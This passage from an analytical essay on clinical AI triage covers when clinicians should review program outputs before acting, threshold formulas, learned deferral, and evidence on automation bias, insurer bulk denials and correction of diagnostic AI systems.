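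Suppose that a patient who needs treatment loses 0.4 of a day by waiting for review, and that the reviewer stops 60 per cent of wrong treatments. The threshold is then a 75 per cent probability that the patient needs treatment (1.2 ÷ 1.6). Out of 100 patients at that probability, the 75 who need treatment would lose 0.4 of a day each, or 30 days in all. The reviewer would spare 15 of the other 25 a needless treatment, saving 2 days each, which is also 30 days.

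| Wrong treatments stopped (s) | Days lost by waiting (D) | Act first if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 43% |

Treatment is not worth considering, even with a review, below a lower limit of (1 − s)H ÷ [(1 − s)H + B − D], or about 10 per cent for the first row. A service with that reviewer should therefore neither review nor treat patients below 10 per cent, review those between 10 and 75 per cent before any treatment, and treat the rest at once.

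Most sepsis alerts fall in the middle band. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's newer model at four health systems, and the lowest share of flagged patients who had sepsis was 13 per cent. With the invented harms, treating 100 patients flagged at that system immediately would add 70 days in hospital, while reviewing them first would save 29. The 13 per cent is an average, so a few of those patients may have been so likely to have sepsis that treating them before review would have been right.

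The two limits meet when D equals sB. Review before action can therefore be the best choice for a patient only if the share of the benefit lost by waiting is smaller than the share of wrong treatments that the reviewer stops. For example, a reviewer who stops 60 per cent of wrong treatments can justify a delay only if it loses less than 60 per cent of the benefit. If the review finishes after the review deadline, D equals B, so even a reviewer who stops every wrong treatment cannot justify the delay.

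Real reviewers sometimes block a treatment the patient needs. If they do so for a share m of patients who need it, D in the formula becomes D + m(B − D). Wrongly blocking 1 in 20 of these patients lowers the first threshold in the table from 75 to 61 per cent. This small error rate has a large effect because a blocked patient loses the whole benefit of treatment, while a delayed one loses only a twentieth of it.

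### When poor review seems to favour no review

The second row of the table is worrying because the threshold falls as the reviewer gets worse, which lets the program treat more patients without review. If the reviewer catches no errors, the threshold is zero. A hospital could give its doctors ten seconds per case, find that they stop few errors, and cite the formula to justify removing them.

The algebra is right, but it compares only two options. For 100 patients, each with a 60 per cent chance of infection, acting first saves 400 days in hospital, reviewing first with the poor reviewer saves 392, and reviewing first with the good reviewer saves 424. Dropping the poor review would therefore save 8 more days, while improving it to the good reviewer's standard would save 32 more. The formula treats s as fixed, although the service largely determines s by deciding who reviews, for how long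 and with what information. The service also has to measure s, because a reviewer's qualifications don't show how many errors they catch.

If better review is not available, the service can often make the first step reversible. For example, a nurse can take blood and prepare the first dose while the doctor reads the notes. If that cuts the loss from waiting to 0.1 of a day, the threshold for giving the drug unreviewed rises to 92 per cent with the good reviewer and 80 per cent with the poor one, so nearly every patient gets both a prompt start and a review.

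Sometimes the best option is not to deploy the program. Among 100 patients with a 15 per cent chance of infection, acting first adds 50 days in hospital and a review by the poor reviewer adds 22, so leaving them untreated would be better than either. The review formula doesn't test whether treatment is worthwhile, so a service should check the ordinary treatment threshold first. It should also allow for the patients whom doctors would have found without the program, since it adds little for them.

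### Probabilities, harms and free reviewers

The formula works only if p is a true probability. If a program gives 100 patients a calibrated score of 80 per cent, about 80 of them should have the disease. A program can rank patients well without being calibrated. Halving every probability, for example, would leave the area under the curve unchanged but put many patients on the wrong side of the threshold. Scores can also be too high. If only half the patients with a score of 80 per cent were ill, a service that acted first above 75 per cent would treat them all unreviewed and lose 40 days per 100 patients compared with reviewing them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. Individual clinicians are therefore unlikely to notice poor calibration, so someone has to count outcomes across patients.

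The harms are harder to estimate than the probabilities. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed attempts to set a treatment threshold for tuberculosis (TB). Asked directly how probable TB must be before they would treat it, health workers in Rwanda said 52.5 per cent, and those in a survey across India, Pakistan and Bangladesh said 25 per cent. Thresholds calculated from the outcomes of disease and treatment were mostly 2 or 3 per cent. A threshold of 2.5 per cent implies that the benefit of treating a true case is 39 times the harm of a needless treatment, while 50 per cent implies that the two are equal.

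De Rooij and colleagues suggest that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the gap, because thresholds calculated from the health workers' own estimates of those outcomes were also low. Clinicians seem to count a death caused by their treatment as worse than a death from a disease they left untreated. Adding terms for regret and cost raised the calculated threshold in Rwanda from 2.8 to 11.9 per cent. Whether the calculation should include regret is a question of values that data can't answer.

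A service can still make progress by trying a range of values. With the good reviewer and the short delay, the review threshold is 43 per cent if a patient loses half a day to a needless treatment and 92 per cent if the patient loses eight days. Anyone who accepts that range agrees that patients below 43 per cent need review first and those above 92 per cent do not, so only the patients in between are in dispute. The range should also differ between patients with the same disease. In a study where clinicians considered hypothetical patients with HIV, the probability of TB above which treating was better than waiting for a rapid test was 23 per cent for an unstable hospital patient and 97 per cent for a stable one.

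The third assumption is that a reviewer is available. In the earlier example, one clinician can finish 6 cases an hour. If λ cases arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (6 − λ) hours. Suppose 0.4 of a day is lost for every hour of waiting.

| Cases sent for review each hour | Average time to a decision | Days lost by waiting (D) | Act first above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 0.13 | 90% |
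| 5 | 1 hour | 0.4 | 75% |
| 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.33 | 47% |

The right threshold therefore depends on how many other patients are waiting, and the threshold in turn changes that number. This table understates the delay a review causes, because it includes only the patient's own wait. At 5 cases an hour, one extra case adds about six hours of waiting in total, one for that patient and five for the other patients combined. A service that applies the formula to each patient separately will send too many cases to a busy reviewer.

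### Learning which cases to hand over

If a reviewer can't see everyone in the middle band, the service has to choose whom to review first. In the worked example, review adds most at the treatment threshold of 20 per cent, not at the highest scores. Treating and not treating are equally good at that threshold, and a second opinion is most likely to change which option is better. Review saves 88 days per 100 patients there, compared with 24 at a probability of 60 per cent.

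Reviewing the program's least certain grades first assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case, which is unlikely. Suppose a program grades 70 per cent of rashes and 85 per cent of chest pains correctly. The reviewing GP, who has only the patient's message and a blurred photograph, gets 68 per cent of the rashes and 96 per cent of the chest pains right. This ordering would send the GP the rashes, where review slightly reduces accuracy, when the GP's time would be better spent on the chest pains.

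Developers can use learned deferral to look for such differences in data. A system defers a case when it hands it to a clinician instead of acting on its own output. Developers collect past cases for which they know the program's answer, the clinician's decision and what turned out to be right. They then train a model to predict how much worse the program is likely to do than the clinician on each new case. The system defers the case if the predicted difference exceeds a threshold, which the developers set according to how much they value the clinician's time.

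The weak point is the penalty the system applies for deferring a case to a clinician. Developers usually set it so that the system defers a share of cases that the staff can handle, say 30 per cent. If two of three reviewers are off sick, a system with a fixed penalty will still defer 30 per cent, and the queue will grow until the delay does more harm than the reviews prevent. The service can let the penalty rise with the length of the queue, but then a patient whose message would get a doctor's review on Tuesday morning may get none on Friday night. The training data also reflect how clinicians performed when the developers collected them. A tired GP with 40 cases waiting may no longer get 96 per cent of the chest pains right. And if the past clinicians could see the program's answer before they decided, the data don't show how well they would have judged alone.

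### A rule that can fail its own test

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a more cautious arrangement in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They registered the study in November 2026, after completing the main analyses. In their system, a small language model running on a hospital's own computers questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. It then grades on a five-step scale whether it has collected enough evidence for a diagnosis, without access to its earlier reasoning or its answer. Although the system was designed for diagnosis, its rule for accepting a result could also be used in triage.

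The hospital first decides what share of cases to accept without review, which was half in the main analysis. It runs the system on 120 to 300 local cases with known diagnoses, finds the score that separates the top half, and fixes that score as the cut-off for future patients. The system passes if its diagnostic accuracy on the accepted cases is at least 95 per cent after an allowance for chance (the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). If it fails, the hospital may try a slower version that runs each case five times and takes the consensus. If that also fails, every case goes to a clinician.

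The allowance for chance makes the test stricter than it sounds. It allows at most three errors among 150 accepted cases, and none among 60. Fixing the share in advance also prevents the hospital from choosing whichever cut-off happened to look best on its sample. When Qiu and colleagues chose cut-offs that way, the cut-offs did noticeably worse on new cases.

They simulated the procedure 200 times on each of several sets of records. On seven common acute conditions, 98.9 per cent of the accepted diagnoses were correct, and the single-run version passed in 98 per cent of simulations. On abdominal pain, where the diseases resemble each other more, most simulations needed the five-run version. In 3.5 per cent of them, the hospital would have approved a system whose accuracy then fell below 95 per cent on new patients. On a mixture of specialties, only 55 per cent of the accepted diagnoses were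 correct, and every simulation returned all cases to clinicians. A much larger model raised the figure to 86 per cent but still failed, even with the target relaxed to 90 per cent.

A procedure that can rule out using the system is better than choosing a plausible cut-off and going live, but it certifies only average accuracy. An accepted group that is 95 per cent correct can contain a rare disease that the system nearly always gets wrong. In the liver cancer records, all the accepted cases had the more common of two cancers, and accuracy fell towards the target or below it once the rarer cancer made up about a fifth of patients. The hospital would have to repeat the certification as its mix of patients changes. The target also counts every error equally, whereas the threshold formulas are designed to account for some errors being more harmful than others.

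In the three sets of simulated consultations, the same small model made the diagnoses and judged whether they were correct, though a larger model gave the same verdict in more than 99 per cent of the acute cases. Nobody has tried the protocol on live patients, and the study did not measure clinicians' time. Their time matters because the protocol's safeguard is to return all cases to them. A hospital that had cut its reviewing staff because it expected to accept half the cases would have too few clinicians to review them all.

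### Two thousand text messages

Both the formula and the protocol need a tool to separate urgent cases from the rest. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current tools can do this for text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Three doctors read each of 2,000 messages from Virginia, Washington and Ohio and found a hazard, such as a cardiac symptom or a worsening of drug use, in 165. Thirteen tools then classified the same messages. They included keyword rules, conventional machine-learning models, a system already in use, and three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

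A tool had to reach 80 per cent on both sensitivity and specificity to triage without a doctor. No single tool did, nor did any of 217 ways of combining the tools' votes or 156 ways of running two in sequence. The best balanced single tool reached 59 per cent on both measures. The language models missed most hazards despite instructions to put safety first. GPT-5.5 detected 32 per cent of hazards, Claude 30 per cent and Gemini 2 per cent.

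The same models scored far better on 41 scenarios written by doctors. Given eight similar labelled messages with each case, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught every hazard in the scenarios. On the real messages, the same help reduced their sensitivity to 22 and 26 per cent. A hospital that relied on the scripted test would have had no warning that the models would miss most hazards in real messages. The results apply to those versions of the models and to patients who used emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid.

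Basu and colleagues also tried a rule that sends a message to a clinician if two or more tools flag it. The rule caught 93.9 per cent of hazards and missed 5, but it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages. Picking the same share of messages at random would have caught about 88 per cent of hazards, so the thirteen tools together added roughly 6 percentage points.

The rule also depended less on the tools' combined judgement than it appears. Two of the tools each flagged about nine in ten messages. By the study's figures, those two agreed on about 1,680 messages, or roughly 96 per cent of those the rule sent to clinicians.

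Among the messages that the rule left unread, 1 in 24 contained a hazard, half the rate among all messages. If a message takes a minute to read, the clinicians save 24 minutes for each hazard they never see. For most services, that saving would not justify missing the hazard, though Basu and colleagues did not measure reading time. Their plan also escalates a message automatically if seven or more tools flag it (60 of the 878). Only a quarter of those messages contained a hazard. That is well below every threshold in the first table, so if escalation meant anything more consequential than an early phone call, a clinician should also read those messages before they are escalated. The tools' probabilities were visibly miscalibrated, even though the researchers had calibrated them on other messages from the same service.

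### A score with two cut-offs

One large American hospital used a review threshold much like the ones calculated above. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial program there that scored patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th, it sent the patient's doctor information from the records and asked whether the patient would benefit.

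The program predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but the hospital needed to know who was ill. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to care. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients therefore had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the score had treated equally ill patients equally, Black patients' share of those above the cut-off would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Checking the score against costs could not have revealed this error, because the score was well calibrated for costs.

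The doctors had a chance to correct this, since many of the sicker Black patients were in the score band that the hospital referred to them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been chosen at random within each score band, at the hospital's actual enrolment rate for that band. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could be due to chance. Enrolment also depended on factors besides the doctors' judgement, such as the location of the patient's practice. Only 1.3 per cent of the yearly patient records showed enrolment, so many patients above the automatic cut-off never joined.

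The doctors saw one patient at a time, and a single record can't show that Black patients tend to be sicker than other patients with the same score. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent, a change nearly ten times as large as the one the doctors' decisions made.

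## What makes a clinician's review meaningful

The doctors at that American hospital could read the records, judge who was ill and recommend extra help, yet they corrected little of the score's bias. A clinician's name beside a decision is therefore weak evidence that anyone protected the patient. A meaningful review meets five conditions. It ends before the review deadline. The reviewer sees evidence beyond the system's summary, has the skill to judge it, and can change the outcome without being penalised. The service can also show that its reviewers catch errors.

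A review that meets only four of these five conditions can still fail the patient. In the earlier hypothetical, the software graded a woman's tight chest as routine at 5 p.m. on Monday. A clinician has to open her form by 9.55 a.m. on Tuesday to get her to hospital before her heart attack.

| The condition that fails | What happens to her |
|---|---|
| Before the deadline | An experienced GP reads the whole form, suspects angina and calls an ambulance, but at 11 a.m. |
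| Evidence beyond the summary | The GP opens the case at 8.30 a.m., but the screen shows only "chest discomfort, three days" and leaves out the stairs |
| Skill | A clinician new to triage reads "tight on the stairs" at 8.30 a.m. and takes it for a strained muscle |
| Freedom to change the outcome | The GP suspects angina, but the practice reprimands anyone who upgrades more than 5 per cent of requests, and the GP has reached the limit |
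| Errors caught | The GP has the time, the form, the training and the authority, but has approved 400 grades in a row and approves this one too |

The first four conditions still matter when a service measures how often its reviewers catch errors, because a catch rate takes months to measure and holds only for the circumstances in which the service measured it. A service can check the first four before it treats its first patient, and they help to explain a low catch rate. They can also conflict. The easiest way to meet a deadline is to spend less time on each case, and a reviewer with ten seconds won't open the patient's record.

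### Evidence beyond the summary

A reviewer who sees only what the program wrote can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. Review works much better when the reviewer can compare the output with something else. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. People who correct such notes can usually check them against a recording or their own memory of the consultation. Even then, omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

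Showing the program's sources is a common remedy, but it can backfire. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

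When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors who thought that no citation supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so a doctor who was already wavering may have read the source more generously. Still, the result suggests that the extra evidence should come from the patient, for example through the original form, the ECG tracing or a phone call, because a program that has misjudged a case can also select a source that fits its mistake.

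A clinician can also mistake their own diagnosis, repeated by a language model, for a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a model may absorb a diagnosis the clinician has typed and return it as though it were independent analysis. For example, a GP who writes "probably muscular" and gets back "musculoskeletal pain" has only had their own opinion reworded.

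### Skill and the pull of a wrong answer

Even a skilled clinician who has the original evidence can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The best-known measurement of this bias in medicine is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

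| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison is with mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so part of the gap comes from the help that suggestion gave. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The AI was also simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

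Experience protected readers more fully in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 in 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 in 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 in 30 as unremarkable either way. A false alarm marks a spot on the scan that an expert can inspect and dismiss, which may be easier than resisting a wrong grade for a whole image.

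Training in AI does not replace knowledge of the clinical task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the rest, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

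That average probably understates the effect of each wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the first group was sound. If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the gap on the three flawed cases was closer to 28 points. Doctors could also choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did. Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI.

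Harm was much rarer in a trial of a more accurate program, but more because the program was seldom wrong than because readers were vigilant. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which readers lost accuracy after seeing the AI in 0.6 per cent of observations, and clearly adopted its error in 0.2 per cent, or 12 observations. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, so it misled readers in one in ten of the cases where it could have. In some of the rest, the reader may have been wrong before seeing the AI.

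### Insurers' bulk denials

A case from American health insurance raises the question of whether a quick signature can count as a review. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A rule-based program called PxDx compared the code for each treatment with a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. At that speed, the rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 15,000 hours they would have taken at three minutes each.

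Cigna disputes this account, describing the program as simple sorting technology that speeds up payment and pointing out that the patients had already received their treatment. The point about timing has some force, because an appeal can reverse a refused payment but nothing can reverse a refused operation. The doctors were also qualified and had the power to approve, but if the report is right, they had no evidence about the patient.

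It is harder to tell whether reading the full records would have changed the decision. If a list of codes is enough to decide a claim, a doctor who opens the file adds nothing, and the insurer could drop the doctor's signature and defend its list openly. If the policy promises that a doctor will decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, the doctor has to look at information the codes leave out. An insurer could test whether the codes are enough by giving other doctors the full records for a random sample of rejected claims and counting how many rejections they reverse.

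A dispute about another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns whether reviewers are free to change the outcome. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth says the prediction is a guide and does not decide coverage. A reviewer under such a target could read the whole record and still be unable to act on what they read.

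Patients have sued both companies. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let two contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed and dismissed the others. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna proceed. Neither of these early rulings decided whether the reviews were adequate.

### Messages sent unedited

Doctors can also approve errors when no employer is pushing them to. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in some of them. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by Epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous messages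 on average.

Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80 per cent said the drafts reduced their mental workload. A hospital that surveyed its reviewers would have judged them a success. A reviewer's confidence can also rise for the wrong reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed their confidence in a grade but not the grade itself mostly did so because they trusted the AI over their first judgement.

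*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots adopted few AI drafts and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them. These findings don't necessarily contradict the simulation, because a doctor can shorten a reply or soften its tone without noticing a wrong dose. A service that wants to know whether review corrects errors has to count the errors before and after review, not just the edits.

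### From harmful advice to the patient's record

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, traced harmful advice into patients' records. They studied 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. The clinicians, mostly clinical officers who diagnose and prescribe without being doctors, could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o for comments, then change the notes or ignore the advice. A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

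The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent. The clinician appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final record in 67. In the other 48, the clinician did not act on it. These clinicians met most of the conditions for a meaningful review. They had the patient in front of them, were trained for the work and kept full authority over the decision.

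Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians followed 58 per cent of the harmful advice but only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. This contrast probably exaggerates how readily clinicians follow bad advice. The 22 per cent matches the 118 consultations in which the tool's advice reduced a risk, out of 547 whose first draft contained a safety problem. A consultation could count among the 118 only if the clinician changed something. A later check of the most serious harmful cases found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In those cases, the final record would match the advice even if the clinician had ignored the screen.

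In those cases, the clinician, not the program, made the error, and the failure was a missed chance to correct it. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm from the 67, although the study looked back at records and had no comparison group.

### When the system carries on after a correction

A triage program that books one appointment makes one decision, but newer systems decide again whenever a result arrives. A reviewer who corrects one step may leave the next one wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 cases: 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department, 96 cardiology admissions from an American database and 108 teaching cases from several specialties.

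They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Seven systems built on language models handled the Chinese cases, and four of those also handled the rest. None of the seven saw the real clinicians' opinions.

Among the Chinese cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2 per cent (confidence interval 43 to 67 per cent) included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2 per cent for the American admissions and 39.6 per cent for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 per cent of the Chinese cases, but 35.2 per cent of those still included a potentially harmful decision. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action. A reviewer who checks only the final diagnosis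 would therefore approve many sequences in which a patient might have gone without treatment for a day.

In the second part of the study, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a correction. They stopped 150 sequences at the first error in each and restarted them from that point with different feedback. One version stated only that the decision was not accepted and that the system should reconsider. Another stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.

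| Result | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The original error was gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The error was gone and the next decision was defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A correction written in ordinary prose worked about as well as the same correction in a structured format, so the effect came from the content. A reviewer who can only click "reject" usually leaves the error in place.

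The 30.2 per cent in the last row is about 10 percentage points higher than the rate of new problems after a bare rejection (confidence interval 2 to 19), so only that excess can be attributed to the corrections. Chen and colleagues found few faults in the corrections. They suspect that systems kept applying a correction after new results had made it out of date. If a doctor tells a system on Monday to withhold a blood thinner because of a possible bleed, and a scan rules out the bleed on Tuesday, the system may go on withholding it. The doctor therefore needs to look again when the next result arrives.

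These figures measure potential harm in replayed records, and no patient received any of the care. If the system requested a test that the real doctors had never ordered, it could not get a result, however sensible the request. A language model first scored every decision, and clinicians then scored a sample to correct its rates. The model rated 50 per cent of decisions potentially unsafe, but by the clinicians' standard the figure was 23.5 per cent. When ten of the clinicians rated the potential harm of the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

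Each correction in the experiment also started with an error that the audit had already found. In a hospital, a reviewer has to notice the error first, and the drafted-message study suggests that many reviews fail at this step.

### Ways to arrange the review

Recording a reviewer's judgement before the program's answer appears can help protect that judgement, and it makes disagreement visible. The dermatology study used this order, and in 219 of 736 answers only one of the doctor and the model was right. A service could send such disagreements to another clinician, but it would also have to send those where both were wrong in different ways. The order does not remove automation bias, because the doctors gave up their own right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. It also saves no reading time. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*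 (2026), found that doctors did better with the AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it first or second.

Live supervision has a clinician watch the conversation as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary-care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients typed to AMIE, a language-model system from Google, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss. A doctor watched every chat by video link and had to stop it if the patient asked or if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential clinical harm.

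The doctors stopped none of the 100 chats. With that many patients, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancy. Because nobody planted a dangerous error, the result also doesn't show how well the doctors would have caught one.

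The best feature of the arrangement is probably that the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call as soon as the chat ended. The supervisor corrected any mistakes then, so an error could be undone within a few minutes. The clinician who later saw the patient also received the transcript and a summary. But live supervision requires one doctor for every chat, so a service that wants to save doctors' time can use it to test a system but not to run it for long.

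Delayed sign-off is cheaper and suits problems that can wait. The system talks to the patient and drafts advice, which the patient receives only after a doctor has approved or rewritten it. Google has tested a version of AMIE that works this way, using actors as patients. One doctor can review many conversations in a row, at a convenient time, but can't ask the patient a question the system didn't ask unless the service allows for a call back.

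Warnings can direct attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier when the error is planted than when it is one that several models would make themselves. Explanations may help less. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

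None of these arrangements measures the catch rate, but a service can do so by planting test errors. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A triage service could add invented requests with a grade it knows to be wrong, and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer has acted. The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent.

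Planted errors also have drawbacks. Each one takes reading time from a real patient, and reviewers may recognise an invented patient who has no history. They should also be rare. In the Pakistani trial, half the advice in one group was wrong, which could have made an attentive doctor suspicious, whereas a reviewer who meets one error in 200 cases has little reason to be on guard. The alternative of counting how often reviewers change a result is worse, because a reviewer who never changes anything may be checking a program that makes no errors or may not be reading.

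### When the clinician makes the result worse

If a program is accurate enough, a clinician who reviews its answers may spoil more right ones than they correct wrong ones. The evidence for this worry is good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors and AI working together did better than doctors alone but not clearly better than the AI alone.

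Simple arithmetic shows when it happens. Let a be the share of cases the program gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and m the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if c(1 − a) is greater than ma, which means

c ÷ m > a ÷ (1 − a).

If a program is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be at least 4 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, or review will lower accuracy. If the program is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be at least 19 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of that program's errors must therefore spoil no more than about 3 per cent of its right answers.

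In the dermatology study, the model alone was right in 644 of 736 answers (87.5 per cent), compared with 82.6 per cent for the doctors who had seen its answers. If we treat the doctors as the model's reviewers, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34 per cent) and replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones (10 per cent). The first rate is about 3 times the second, but it needed to be 7 times the second for the review to break even. Although the model's answers helped the doctors, using the doctors as reviewers would have lowered its accuracy.

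Clinicians in Kenya also resisted good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial of a later version of the tool, in which a language model checks the clinician's work and raises a red alert if it detects a serious problem. A panel rated 91.8 per cent of 1,000 outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians ignored 23.2 per cent of them entirely, and the panel considered 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. However, treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, according to ReachMD, a difference that was not statistically significant. A panel's approval of the advice is therefore weak evidence that clinicians harmed patients by rejecting it.

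The objection also depends on what kind of test showed the program to be accurate. Written cases and multiple-choice questions contain facts that someone has already collected and organized. When Basu and colleagues tested language models on text messages, models that excelled on scripted cases missed most of the hazards.

The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose leaving an urgent patient in the routine queue is ten times as bad as upgrading a patient who could have waited. If the program's errors all leave urgent patients in the routine queue and the reviewer's are all needless upgrades, the required ratio for a program that is right 95 per cent of the time falls from 19 to 1.9, which many reviewers could manage. A service can create this situation by letting a reviewer raise a patient's urgency alone but requiring a second clinician's agreement to lower it. In the NHS 111 calls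 that Sexton and colleagues followed, such a rule might have protected some of the very ill callers whose priority clinicians lowered. It would also have kept many of the false alarms that the clinicians removed, so the service would need enough ambulances and appointments to absorb them.

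## Pathways that act without a clinician's review

If reviewers can make a good program's results worse, a service may reasonably ask why it employs them, and some services no longer use them for part of their work. These services send a letter or book an appointment based on the program's grade alone, and no clinician considers the case until the patient comes back or arrives for the appointment.

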